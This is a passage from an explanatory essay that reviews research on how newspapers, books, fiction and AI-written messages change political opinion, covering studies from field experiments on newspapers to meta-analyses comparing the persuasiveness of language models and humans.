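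The *Post* and the *Times* both helped the Democratic candidate, but if newspapers persuade through their slant, the *Times* should have helped the Republican. Among people who said they had voted, the *Post* raised the Democrat's share by 11.2 percentage points and the *Times* by 7.4, although the second figure is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The difference between the two papers could easily be due to chance.

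The study suggests that the news mattered more than the slant. It was a bad autumn for Republicans, with casualties in Iraq, a scandal over the leaked identity of a CIA officer and a failed Supreme Court nomination. The two newspapers treated these stories differently, but both printed them. The Democratic candidate was also fairly conservative, so the *Times* did not attack him very hard. With a sample this small, the experiment could also have missed a real difference between the newspapers.

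These effects may be smaller than they appear. Across all respondents, including nonvoters, receiving either paper raised the Democratic vote by 6.6 points, but it raised the share of people who read a newspaper at least several times a week by only 7.2 points. If the whole effect came from these new regular readers, nearly all of them would have had to change their vote. Some people who read the free paper only occasionally were probably influenced too. The estimate is also probably too high, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance in a small sample.

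The newspapers did not significantly change what people knew about the news or their stated opinions on Iraq, President Bush and the parties. Gerber and colleagues note that people can revise their view of a candidate as they read and then forget the facts that changed their minds. That could explain why knowledge didn't increase, but not why opinions of Bush and his party stayed roughly the same while votes shifted. Foos and Bischof point out that most Americans already had firm views on Iraq by 2005, which would have made them hard to change in a few weeks.

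### The same stories in a laboratory and at home

In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) directly tested how much difference it makes when people can ignore a newspaper. They randomly split 12,000 registered voters in and around Tallahassee, Florida, all from households that did not subscribe to the local paper, into two halves. They invited one half to a university computer room, where 417 people turned up and a random group of them read four stories from the *Tallahassee Democrat*. In the other half, 3,000 households received a free month of the Sunday paper, which contained the same stories, and 3,000 did not. Of these 6,000 people, 1,135 returned a postal survey with the same questions asked in the computer room.

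The stories were mostly about Governor Rick Scott's plans to cut jobs and benefits for state workers, and they were unflattering to him. The table shows the four questions on which the laboratory and home results differed significantly.

| | Laboratory, without stories | Laboratory, with stories | Home, without paper | Home, with paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Governor Scott | 32% | 23% | 26% | 27% |
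| Approve of Scott on the economy | 33% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Name the state budget as the most important issue | 23% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| Favour cuts to property and business taxes | 38% | 25% | 30% | 27% |

In the laboratory, the stories shifted answers to six of the survey's 17 questions by 4 to 13 percentage points, but they had no clear effect on any of those six at home. On ten others, they made no detectable difference in either place, often because they barely mentioned the subject. On the last question, about cutting spending or raising taxes, they had an effect only at home.

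Jerit and colleagues suggest that laboratory effects might be larger because people in a laboratory have few distractions, know that someone is studying them and answer questions minutes after reading. The people at home answered days or weeks later. Among those who returned the survey within the first week, three of the four differences in the table were no longer significant, which suggests that time explains part of the gap. However, people chose when to reply, so that comparison isn't random.

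The home results also include people who never opened the paper, so they reflect how many people read the stories and how long any effect lasted, as well as the change among readers. If few people read the stories, the result would be near zero even if those few were persuaded. This fits an earlier study, *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010), which found that information about Medicare and immigration changed attitudes in national survey experiments. Two real government announcements on the same subjects affected people who were exposed to them but had no discernible effect on the public as a whole.

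Even attentive readers may learn something from a news article without changing their politics. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, and about 15,000 participants in total. They randomly varied whether people saw true or false news about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equality. This greatly changed people's factual beliefs but had roughly no effect on their political attitudes or the policies they favoured, at least in the short term. Op-ed writers tell readers what to conclude from the facts, which may be one reason the Cato study found much larger effects on opinion.

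### Getting people to talk about a subject

Newspapers can also influence the public by choosing which subjects to cover. The best experimental evidence comes from King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. After nearly five years of negotiation, they persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to publish stories on the same subject at the same time, within a broad policy area such as immigration, climate or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and chose at random which week the stories would run. They then compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks. They ran the experiment 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

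On the first day, the stories increased discussion of the policy area by 19 per cent. Over the week they produced about 13,000 extra posts, equal to 63 per cent of a normal day's discussion, or about 10 per cent of a normal week's. Part of the increase came from more people posting. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans and had disappeared by the sixth day.

This is a large response to about three articles in small publications, but people can post more about a subject without changing their views. The balance of opinion in the posts did move 2.3 percentage points towards the position taken in the articles. King and colleagues avoid calling this persuasion, because the balance can also shift when one side posts more than the other. Suppose a subject usually gets 1,000 posts a week, split evenly between two sides. A set of articles prompts another 100 posts, 75 from people who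 already agreed with the articles and 25 from people who already disagreed. The share on the articles' side rises from 50 to 52.3 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

Drawing attention to a subject can still have political consequences. Politicians may respond to what people are talking about, and a party gains when voters think about its opponents' failures, as may have happened in Virginia. But attention is easy to lose. In Tallahassee, reading four stories in a laboratory made people 10 points more likely to call the state budget the most important issue, while receiving the same stories at home made no difference.

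### Repetition and loyal readers

The experiments in Virginia and Florida lasted weeks, whereas *The Sun* campaigned against European integration for decades. Foos and Bischof suggest that political scientists may consider media effects small because they usually study small, one-off interventions. Foos and Bischof expect large effects when coverage is one-sided, sustained, and about a new issue on which most people have not formed strong opinions.

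They also think it helped that *The Sun* was a tabloid. People who take little interest in politics are easier to persuade than those who follow it closely, but they rarely see political arguments. Many *Sun* readers bought the paper for football and celebrity gossip but also came across its views on Europe, whereas someone who opens an op-ed has usually chosen to read about politics.

A language model could easily supply the repetition, writing a different column against the EU every day for thirty years at almost no cost. But *The Sun* didn't need many writers for its campaign. It ran 62 editorials on European integration in five years, about one a month, which a single journalist could have written alongside other work. Its advantage was that it sold around 3.6 million copies a day to regular buyers. An owner with an audience like that can already run a long campaign with human writers,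 and AI would only make the campaign slightly cheaper.

Peterson and Allamong (2021), in *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, ran two survey experiments, with about 11,000 participants in total, on how Americans respond to news outlets they have never heard of. People were much less willing to choose articles from these outlets than from familiar ones. But when the researchers assigned them an article, it changed their opinions about as much under an unknown name as under a well-known one, even among people who would have preferred to avoid the unknown outlet. So a new website of AI-written opinion could probably persuade the people who read it, but it would have to build an audience, and few people would choose to read an outlet they didn't know.

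Offering AI-written articles to many small outlets that already have readers might be more effective. King and colleagues showed that a few such outlets can increase national discussion of a subject by covering it together, and a small newsroom may welcome free articles. But the campaign would need many editors to cooperate, and arranging that took the researchers far longer than writing three articles would. To resemble what *The Sun* did, the campaign would also have to continue for years and go largely unanswered.

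## What reading a whole book does to people's views

Few researchers have measured how reading a whole book changes people's opinions. Most persuasion experiments take minutes, while a book takes hours or days, and participants may not finish it. The best evidence comes from a university that sent the same book to all its new students. Hormes, Rozin and colleagues reported the results in *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* (2013). They knew of no earlier study that had tracked a book's effect on health-related attitudes over a long period.

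### A university's summer reading

Each year the University of Pennsylvania mails a book to about 2,000 incoming students and asks them to read it before they arrive. In 2007 it chose *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, Michael Pollan's 464-page bestseller about where American food comes from. Pollan mixes argument with personal stories, such as buying a newborn calf and following its life to the slaughterhouse.

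Hormes and colleagues surveyed students on an introductory psychology course around the start of term, comparing freshmen, who had been sent the book, with older students, who had not. A year later, when the students who had been sent the book were sophomores, they surveyed the next class on the same course. Students could take the course only once, so the second survey covered different people. Both surveys asked how far students agreed with seven statements, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher average agreement was among students who had been sent the book than among the others.

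| Attitude | Difference in 2007 (points) | Difference in 2008 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the American food supply is declining | 1.95 | 0.54 |
| Opposed to subsidies that promote eating corn | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| Inclined to buy organic food | 1.30 | −0.08 |
| Inclined to buy local produce | 0.89 | −0.32 |
| Reluctant to eat meat | 0.87 | −0.16 |
| Committed to the environmental movement | 0.87 | −0.27 |
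| Distrusts major corporations | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Average of all seven | 1.11 | 0.07 |

The first-year difference of 1.1 points is about 0.6 SD, close to the average effect of the op-eds in the Cato study. A year later, the overall difference had almost disappeared. Only the first two attitudes in the table still differed significantly, and those differences had shrunk to a quarter to a half of their original size.

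Hormes and colleagues suggest that these two effects lasted because the topics were new to most students and the beliefs didn't require them to do anything. Students can keep opposing corn subsidies without changing what they eat, but those who decide to give up meat have to avoid it at every meal, and if they start eating it again, they may also drop the attitude that led them to give it up.

The first-year estimate is imprecise. Judging from the published test statistics, only about 310 of the 594 students entered the main comparison, and at most about 50 of them were older students. With the margin of error, the overall difference could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 points. This imprecision is also why only the first two differences in the 2007 column were statistically significant on their own, although all seven were in the expected direction.

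The university didn't assign the book at random within the class, so the two groups also differed in age and experience of college. A comparison with the next year's freshmen, who were the same age but had a different summer book, gives a difference of 0.8 points, which supports the idea that the book had an effect. But some attitudes changed between the two years for other reasons. For instance, distrust of corporations was much lower in 2008 even among students never assigned Pollan's book.

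Students also attended a lecture and discussion groups about the book, so the study can't separate their effect from that of reading it. Among the freshmen, 54 per cent said they had read all or most of the book, 40 per cent some or a little, and 6 per cent none. The university had sent them the book free and asked them to read it, so people who buy a book on impulse may not read much more of it.

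### Whether length helps

A long book might be more persuasive than an article because it can answer more objections and keep readers thinking about a subject for days. The freshmen who had read more of Pollan's book agreed with it more, with a correlation of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But students who already agreed with Pollan, or who came to agree in the first chapter, may have been more willing to keep reading.

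Testing whether length matters would require randomly assigning people to read a whole book, one chapter or a two-page summary, and then questioning them all at the same later date. The Pennsylvania study did not do this. Its first-year effect was about as large as the effect of a column that takes a few minutes to read, although the two studies used different questions and the students answered later, in some cases weeks after finishing the book. So there is no good evidence that reading a whole book changes people's views more than reading a short piece does.

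### Absorption in a story

Stories may persuade people differently than arguments do. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) uses "transportation" to mean absorption in a story, with the reader's attention, feelings and mental images all focused on its events. Transported readers temporarily lose touch with some of the knowledge they would use to weigh an op-ed's claims, and are less likely to stop and argue. The events may also feel like personal experience, and readers may adopt the beliefs of a character they have come to like.

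Green and Brock measured transportation, or absorption in a story, with 15 questions, such as whether readers had wanted to know how the story ended and whether their minds had wandered. In three of their four experiments, participants read a true story about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed they were, the more their beliefs matched those implied by the story, but people who already held such beliefs may simply have found the story more gripping. The fourth experiment, which used another story, gives better evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs. Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that reduced their absorption, and those readers' beliefs matched the story less closely.

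Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to how much it changed readers' beliefs. A novelist can therefore influence what people believe about the real world without claiming that anything in the book is true. However, the murder story, adapted from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*, was only a few pages long, so the experiments don't show what effect a whole book would have.

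Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find that stories have small to moderate effects. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found correlations of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit it, and 0.19 for attitudes. These are equivalent to differences of 0.3 to 0.4 SD in an experiment with two equal groups. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found a much smaller correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 SD. Audio and video stories had significant effects in those studies, but printed ones did not. People may be unusually hard to persuade about health because they have habits to defend. Researchers who compared stories directly with plain arguments disagree about whether stories are more persuasive, and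 by how much.

The effects of fiction also tend to be short-lived, at least on climate change. Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, ran the first experiment on climate fiction, using two short stories. According to Lit Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction*, readers became slightly more concerned about climate change, but within a month the difference was no longer statistically significant. Appel and Richter (2007), however, reported that a fictional narrative's effects on beliefs grew over time. Both studies used short texts, so they can't settle how long the effect of a novel lasts.

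Outside experiments, people who choose a novel with a message may already agree with it. Empirical Ecocriticism describes a survey of 161 American readers of climate fiction from Matthew Schneider-Mayerson's article "The Influence of Climate Fiction." They were younger, more liberal and more concerned about climate change than people who hadn't read any.

### Karl Marx without the Russian Revolution

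People who believe in the power of books usually point to famous examples, not experiments. Few authors seem to have had more influence than Karl Marx, who wrote *Capital* and, with Friedrich Engels, *The Communist Manifesto*. By 2015 the *Manifesto* was on 3,856 of the college syllabuses in one large database, about as many as Plato's *Republic*. But some of Marx's fame may be due to the Russian Revolution of 1917, when a party of his followers seized power 34 years after his death. In *The Mainstreaming of Marx*, Magness and Makovi (2023) tried to estimate how often other writers would have mentioned him without the revolution.

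They used the synthetic control method, which economists developed for events that affect only one country, region or person. It resembles the difference-in-differences method in the study of *The Sun*, but it doesn't need a single good comparison. Instead, a computer blends several imperfect ones. Magness and Makovi began with 227 authors and counted how often each name appeared every year in a large collection of books scanned by Google. The program then looked for a weighted average of the other authors that followed the mentions of Marx as closely as possible from 1878 to 1916:

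synthetic Marx in a given year = *w*1 × mentions of author 1 + *w*2 × mentions of author 2 + …

No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The program also favours authors who resemble Marx in their language, period and politics. The weights stay fixed after 1916, and from then on the weighted average estimates how often Marx would have been mentioned without the revolution.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that before 1917 Marx gets 10 mentions per million words, the socialist Ferdinand Lassalle gets 8 and the economist Johann Karl Rodbertus gets 13. Weighting Lassalle by 0.6 and Rodbertus by 0.4 gives 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 13 = 10, which matches Marx exactly. If by 1932 Lassalle gets 9 and Rodbertus gets 11, the synthetic Marx gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 11 = 9.8. If the real Marx gets 29, that is about three times the estimate.

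The synthetic Marx was a weighted combination of other people's mentions: 52 per cent Lassalle, 29 per cent Rodbertus and 12 per cent Oscar Wilde, who had written an essay on socialism. Most of the rest was Abraham Lincoln. Mentions of the real Marx and the synthetic one matched closely until 1917, then diverged. By 1932, the real Marx had about three times as many mentions in English-language books as the synthetic one.

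To check whether chance could explain the gap, Magness and Makovi repeated the procedure for 193 other authors, testing each in Marx's place. Only about nine diverged from their synthetic versions after 1917 as much as Marx did, relative to how well those versions had fitted before. That gives a *p*-value of 0.047, just inside the usual limit for statistical significance. The researchers found a similar rise in English-language newspapers and in German books, where mentions of Marx fell after the Nazis took power in 1933 and recovered after 1945. They found no effect in French books. They suggest this is because France already had a strong socialist tradition, but they proposed that explanation after seeing the result.

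### The dispute over the Marx study

The economic historian Joseph Francis rejects both the method and the conclusion in *Should We Quantify Karl Marx?* (2024). He argues that economists knew Marx well in the decade before 1917, that no mixture of other authors can stand in for him, and that mentions measure fame rather than intellectual influence. He also objects to mixing authors with very different numbers of mentions. Lincoln had so many that even a weight of 6 per cent could distort the average.

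Magness and Makovi (2025), in *Synthetic Karl Marx and His Clumsy Critic*, reply that the break in 1917 remains when they compare Marx only with other socialists, or only with authors who had between half and twice as many mentions. These tests largely answer the objection about Lincoln. But Magness and Makovi concede that their method measures changes in the rate of mentions and can't reliably show how famous Marx was to begin with. In eleven academic journals before 1917, they counted 198 mentions of Marx, 195 of the American reformer Henry George and 805 of Adam Smith. Academics clearly knew of Marx, but he was far from dominant.

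Marx's reputation had also grown before the revolution. In *The Dissemination of Marx in England*, Pietrini (2025) applied the same method to an earlier period and found that mentions of Marx in English books began to rise sharply in 1886. A magazine had begun to serialise a translation of *Capital* a few months earlier, and that February a riot in central London made the middle class afraid of socialism. The data are annual, so they can't show whether the translation or the riot mattered more.

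*Marx's Fame* (Durlauf, Gauthier and Parent, 2025) raises the more basic objection that the same data are equally consistent with Marx becoming prominent because of the substance of his ideas. It calls Magness and Makovi's claim "unproven". The Bolsheviks were Marxists, so the revolution was not independent of Marx's ideas, which may have attracted revolutionaries in 1903 for the same reasons that they attracted professors in 1930. The First World War and the unrest that followed might also have led readers to Marx, rather than to Lassalle, even if the Bolsheviks had failed.

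There is good evidence that mentions of Marx rose sharply after 1917, and the revolution very probably caused much of the rise. It is much less certain how his reputation would have fared over the following century without it. Magness and Makovi think he might have become a more specialised subject with several socialist rivals, but they don't claim that he would have been forgotten.

### Why famous books are weak evidence

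Rodbertus is a useful comparison because his theory of exploitation was much like Marx's. In 1890 the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, a leading critic of both, treated Rodbertus as the more important theorist, but few people now read Rodbertus. If the quality of their arguments had determined their fame, their reputations should have been closer.

People remember the books that caught on and forget similar ones that did not. This survivorship bias makes books look more powerful than they are. If 1,000 authors each wrote an equally good book for a different cause, and none of the books had any effect, ten of the causes might still succeed because of a war, a recession or a well-organised movement. Historians of those ten causes would each find an earlier book that made the winning argument, and a reader who knew only those ten cases would conclude that books change history.

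The same problem applies to *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel about slavery. Abolitionists had been campaigning for decades when it came out, and the Civil War that ended slavery began nine years later. The novel may well have won many people over, but the growing conflict over slavery also brought it readers. *Silent Spring* came out in 1962, and the United States banned most uses of DDT ten years later, after an environmental movement had grown up. Carson's book may have helped that movement grow, but it also owes some of its fame to the movement. Neither case allows a comparison like the boycott of *The Sun*, which removed one source of persuasion in one place and left it elsewhere.

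A fairer test would list political books in the year they were published, before anyone knew which would succeed, and follow what happened to all of them. Most would probably have no visible effect on opinion, but a few might have a large effect that an average would hide.

Famous books show that an author can sometimes have a large effect through a small number of readers. Germany's Social Democratic Party had hundreds of thousands of members and millions of voters before the First World War, but it printed only about 16,000 copies of the *Manifesto* between 1895 and 1905, according to figures from the historian Eric Hobsbawm that Magness and Makovi cite. Most of the party's supporters can't have owned one. In Russia, the readers who mattered most were a few revolutionaries. No author could have planned on them later running a state that set up an institute to publish Marx's works and a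 publishing house to translate them.

### How many people a book can reach

For ordinary political books, the number of readers sets a limit on the effect, as it does for op-eds. Suppose that a book sells 500,000 copies in the United States, which would be a big success for a political title, and that each copy has one reader. That is 0.2 per cent of 250 million adults. Suppose also that buyers respond as the Pennsylvania freshmen did. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.6 SD raises the share of readers above the old midpoint of opinion from 50 to about 73 per cent, a gain of 23 percentage points. The immediate shift in public opinion is then

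0.2% × 23 points = 0.046 percentage points,

or 115,000 people. There is no need to subtract buyers who give up halfway, because the freshmen's average already includes students who did. After a year, the two most durable effects in the Pennsylvania study were about 0.2 SD, which is a gain of 8 points. The next table applies these gains to three levels of sales.

| Copies sold | Share of adults | People persuaded at first | People still persuaded after a year |
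|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.02% | 11,500 | 4,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.2% | 115,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 million | 2% | 1.15 million | 400,000 |

The estimates in the last column are high, since the average effect across all seven attitudes had almost disappeared after a year. All the estimates of people persuaded are too high if many buyers already agree with the author.

Even in the bottom row, the shift is less than half a percentage point. Many adults read no books in a typical year, and those who do can choose from an enormous number. If half of American adults read books, a title would have to reach one in 25 of those readers to get 5 million. As with op-eds, even a perfectly persuasive writer, human or AI, could at most slightly more than double the immediate effect without reaching more readers, and reaching more depends on whether people want the book.

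Sales figures don't count people who learn a book's main argument from a review, an author interview or a friend. Suppose there are 20 such people for each of the 500,000 buyers, and that the argument affects them a tenth as much as it affects readers, a gain of 2.3 points. That would add 230,000 people, twice as many as the book persuaded directly. Both the 20 and the tenth are guesses, but they show that a book could change more minds among people who only hear about it than among its readers, even if it affects each of them much less.

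Hormes and colleagues' results barely changed when they left out students who had been assigned the book but hadn't read any of it. Those students may have picked up its message from campus events and classmates, but there were also too few of them in the first year for leaving them out to make much difference either way.

Pietrini describes how shorter, simpler versions of Marx's *Capital*, by Gabriel Deville in France, Edward Aveling in England and Karl Kautsky in Germany, reached more people than the original. Readers of a summary get the main claim and perhaps one striking example, in someone else's words, so a writer who is exceptionally persuasive over 300 pages may have little advantage with this larger audience. A simple idea that reviewers can repeat, or an author whom broadcasters want to interview, could matter more.

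## AI-written arguments compared with human-written ones

Since 2021, researchers have repeatedly compared how persuasively language models and people write. They have nearly always used texts of 100 to 300 words, whereas an op-ed usually runs to 600 or more. Most of the models were general-purpose and not trained specifically to persuade.

### Short messages by amateurs and professionals

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, compared AI models with ordinary Americans in three preregistered experiments with 4,829 participants in November and December 2022. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words supporting a ban on smoking in public places. Members of an online panel who supported the ban wrote another 50 from the same instructions, and the researchers promised $100 for the most persuasive one. Some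 participants read AI messages picked by human judges, who each chose the most promising of five. A control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

The second experiment repeated this design with an assault weapons ban and a newer model, GPT-3.5. The third covered a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration, and compared AI messages only with a control group. The table shows how much each kind of message raised support for the policy compared with the control group, in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

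| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message picked by a human judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four other policies | 3.15 | – | – |

The AI and human messages were about equally persuasive. On both bans, the margin of error rules out a difference much larger than two points in either direction.

All these effects are small. A rise of three points out of 100 equals 0.18 points on a 1-to-7 scale, while the op-eds in the Cato study moved online readers by 0.43 to 0.92 points on their main questions. GPT-3's limitations probably don't explain the gap, because the human-written messages did no better. The op-eds were several times longer and carried the names of a newspaper and an author, and few people feel as strongly about Amtrak's funding as they do about guns.

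The AI messages also had larger effects on people who already supported the policy, so some of the change came from strengthening existing opinions. Robb Willer, who led the research, said in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) that effects of this size would not on their own "destabilize society". He was more concerned that messages reinforcing existing beliefs could increase polarisation.

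In the assault weapons experiment, about 94 per cent of people who read an AI message thought a human had written it, almost the same share as for the human messages. But readers saw the AI authors as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human authors as more inclined to tell stories.

Bai and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much readers' impressions of the messages and their authors accounted for the changes in opinion. The AI messages seemed to persuade readers by coming across as factual, logical and calm, and the human-written ones by coming across as original. This is weak evidence about causes, because readers may have been convinced first and then judged the author to be logical.

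The human writers also used words such as "I" more often, at 0.66 per cent of all words compared with 0.01 per cent for the models. Many guest op-eds depend on personal experience, such as a doctor's account of working in a failing hospital. A model has no such experience, so it would have to invent some or use that of the person named as the author.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 against eight political consultants in an experiment with 4,955 Americans. The consultants wrote 18 messages for and against vaccine mandates, the deportation of illegal immigrants and the claim that American elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote messages of the same average length, 187 words. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4's messages moved readers 3.0 points further than the consultants' did when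 arguing for a statement and 2.4 points further when arguing against it.

GPT-4's whole advantage over the consultants came from right-wing positions. On left-wing positions, they were about equally persuasive. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. The task also differed somewhat from their usual work. They may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than arguments of eight to twelve sentences, and they often work in teams for weeks.

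GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive when it imitated the language of the reader's own party. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) similarly found that messages tailored to each reader were no more persuasive on average than generic ones. These results suggest that a newspaper loses little persuasive power by printing the same column for everyone.

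### Propaganda articles and the choice of drafts

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) is one of the oldest tests and the closest to article length. The researchers started with six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert propaganda campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing each article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each of the six subjects.

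In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 Americans. Each person gave an opinion on four of the subjects without reading about them, and then read an article on each of the other two. Among people who had read nothing on a subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions.

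These gains of 19 to 23 percentage points are about as large as those from the Cato op-eds, but they mostly concern beliefs about facts. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Most participants had probably never heard this, and they had just read an article saying it was true. People can accept a claim like that without changing their view of the wall, much as the German news readers in Anand and colleagues' experiments changed their factual beliefs but not their politics. The human articles were also a weak comparison, since they contained typos and grammatical errors and only 52 per cent of their readers thought they were well written.

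Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended point. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6 per cent, which is not significantly different from agreement for the human-written originals. The researchers also tried giving GPT-3 clearer instructions and better-written examples. When they counted only the most persuasive of the three resulting articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7 per cent, higher than for the originals.

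That last figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same readers' answers to pick the most persuasive articles and to measure their effect, so some of those articles will have ranked highest by luck. A propagandist would need to test drafts on readers to find the most persuasive ones. Judging drafts by eye is less effective. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the messages that people picked from sets of five were only about 0.9 points more persuasive than unpicked ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

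A propagandist can also publish every draft an AI writes. *Generative propaganda*, a study of the state-backed website DC Weekly, found that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

### Whether larger models are more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether larger models write more persuasively. They compared 24 models by their number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The smallest model had 70 million. They assumed that the two largest, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, had 300 billion or more, since the developers had not published their sizes.

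Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. A sample of 25,982 Americans gave their opinion on one of these positions in spring 2024, most of them after reading a message. For comparison, some read messages that human researchers had written and found persuasive in an earlier study.

A model of average size moved readers' opinions by 5.77 points out of 100. The expected difference between two models depended on the ratio of their sizes:

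extra effect = 1.26 × ln(size of larger model ÷ size of smaller model)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a model ten times as large would be 1.26 × ln(10) = 2.9 points more persuasive. Returns diminish because each further 2.9-point gain requires adding ten times as many parameters as the last. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion adds 63 billion, while going from 70 billion to 700 billion adds 630 billion.

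A different curve fitted the data slightly better and levelled off sooner. Under that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only about 1.25 points more. A worse-fitting curve implies that future models could gain up to 5 points. These forecasts are uncertain because the researchers compared the curves in an exploratory analysis and had no data on models that large. The comparisons between existing models are more certain. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

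Larger models probably did better mainly because they made fewer basic mistakes. The smallest ones often wrote incoherently, strayed from the subject or failed to argue for the assigned position. Once the researchers accounted for these failures, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores on the measure of these failures, so they couldn't improve on it. But the measure is very basic and wouldn't detect other improvements, such as choosing better evidence or anticipating objections.

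The choice of message mattered more than the choice of model. After accounting for model size, the standard deviation of the effects was 3.42 points between messages and 0.98 between models. If the messages' effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten would on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or 5.3 points, more persuasive than a typical one. That is more than the expected gain from making the model ten times larger. However, finding the best message would require testing all ten on a large number of readers or training a model to predict their reactions.

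### What newer models have changed

Most evidence on 2026 models comes from conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed political attitudes more than human experts did. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots were more persuasive than campaign adverts. These results are compatible with the study of model size, which tested only fixed messages.

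In the most recent large test of fixed text, which used models from 2025, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs of at least 100 words giving their views on political questions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, their notes or just a number showing how far they agreed. The writers could edit the AI version but did so only 23 per cent of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

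In June 2026, 7,996 other people gave their opinions before and after reading a selection of these paragraphs. The AI versions moved their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. Röttger and colleagues had also measured how much each AI version changed readers' impressions of the writer, for example by making the writer seem more confident or better informed. The AI versions that changed these impressions a lot had an advantage of 2.87 points, while those that changed them little had no detectable advantage.

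The AI versions changed impressions most when the original paragraph was weak. For instance, writers who originally seemed unsure gained far more apparent confidence than those who already seemed sure. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore come from improving poor writing, and a good columnist would have less to gain.

An advantage of one or two points over amateurs is a modest change from the earlier experiments, in which models and people were about equally persuasive. Models from late 2026 may well write more persuasive columns than those from 2025, but experiments have not yet shown this.

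### The average of the experiments and their spread

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including Bai et al. and Goldstein et al. It found no detectable difference on average. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 SD, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. Even the top of that range is less than a fifth of the Cato op-eds' average effect on online readers.

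The 12 results behind this average vary a lot. Hölbling and colleagues report an *I*² of 76 per cent, which means that about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments and the rest is chance. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that in a new experiment, the true difference could favour either the AI-written or the human-written arguments by as much as a quarter of an SD, about half the average effect of a Cato op-ed.

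The cause of this variation is unclear. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, the subject and the format together, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. But this analysis used five variables to explain only 12 results, so the pattern could be noise. When they compared the two formats without the other factors, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

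The meta-analysis is also only partly about fixed texts, since five of its 12 comparisons involved conversations. In two of the other seven, people rated how persuasive pro-vaccination messages seemed, which doesn't show whether the messages changed their minds. None of the texts was classed as longer than 500 words.

A larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, covering 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, also found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* The experiments involved very different kinds of communication, such as AI newscasters and live chats.

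### How a byline affects persuasion

If people distrust AI, labeling a column as AI-written might make it less persuasive, however good its arguments are. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, partly so that people know what they are reading.

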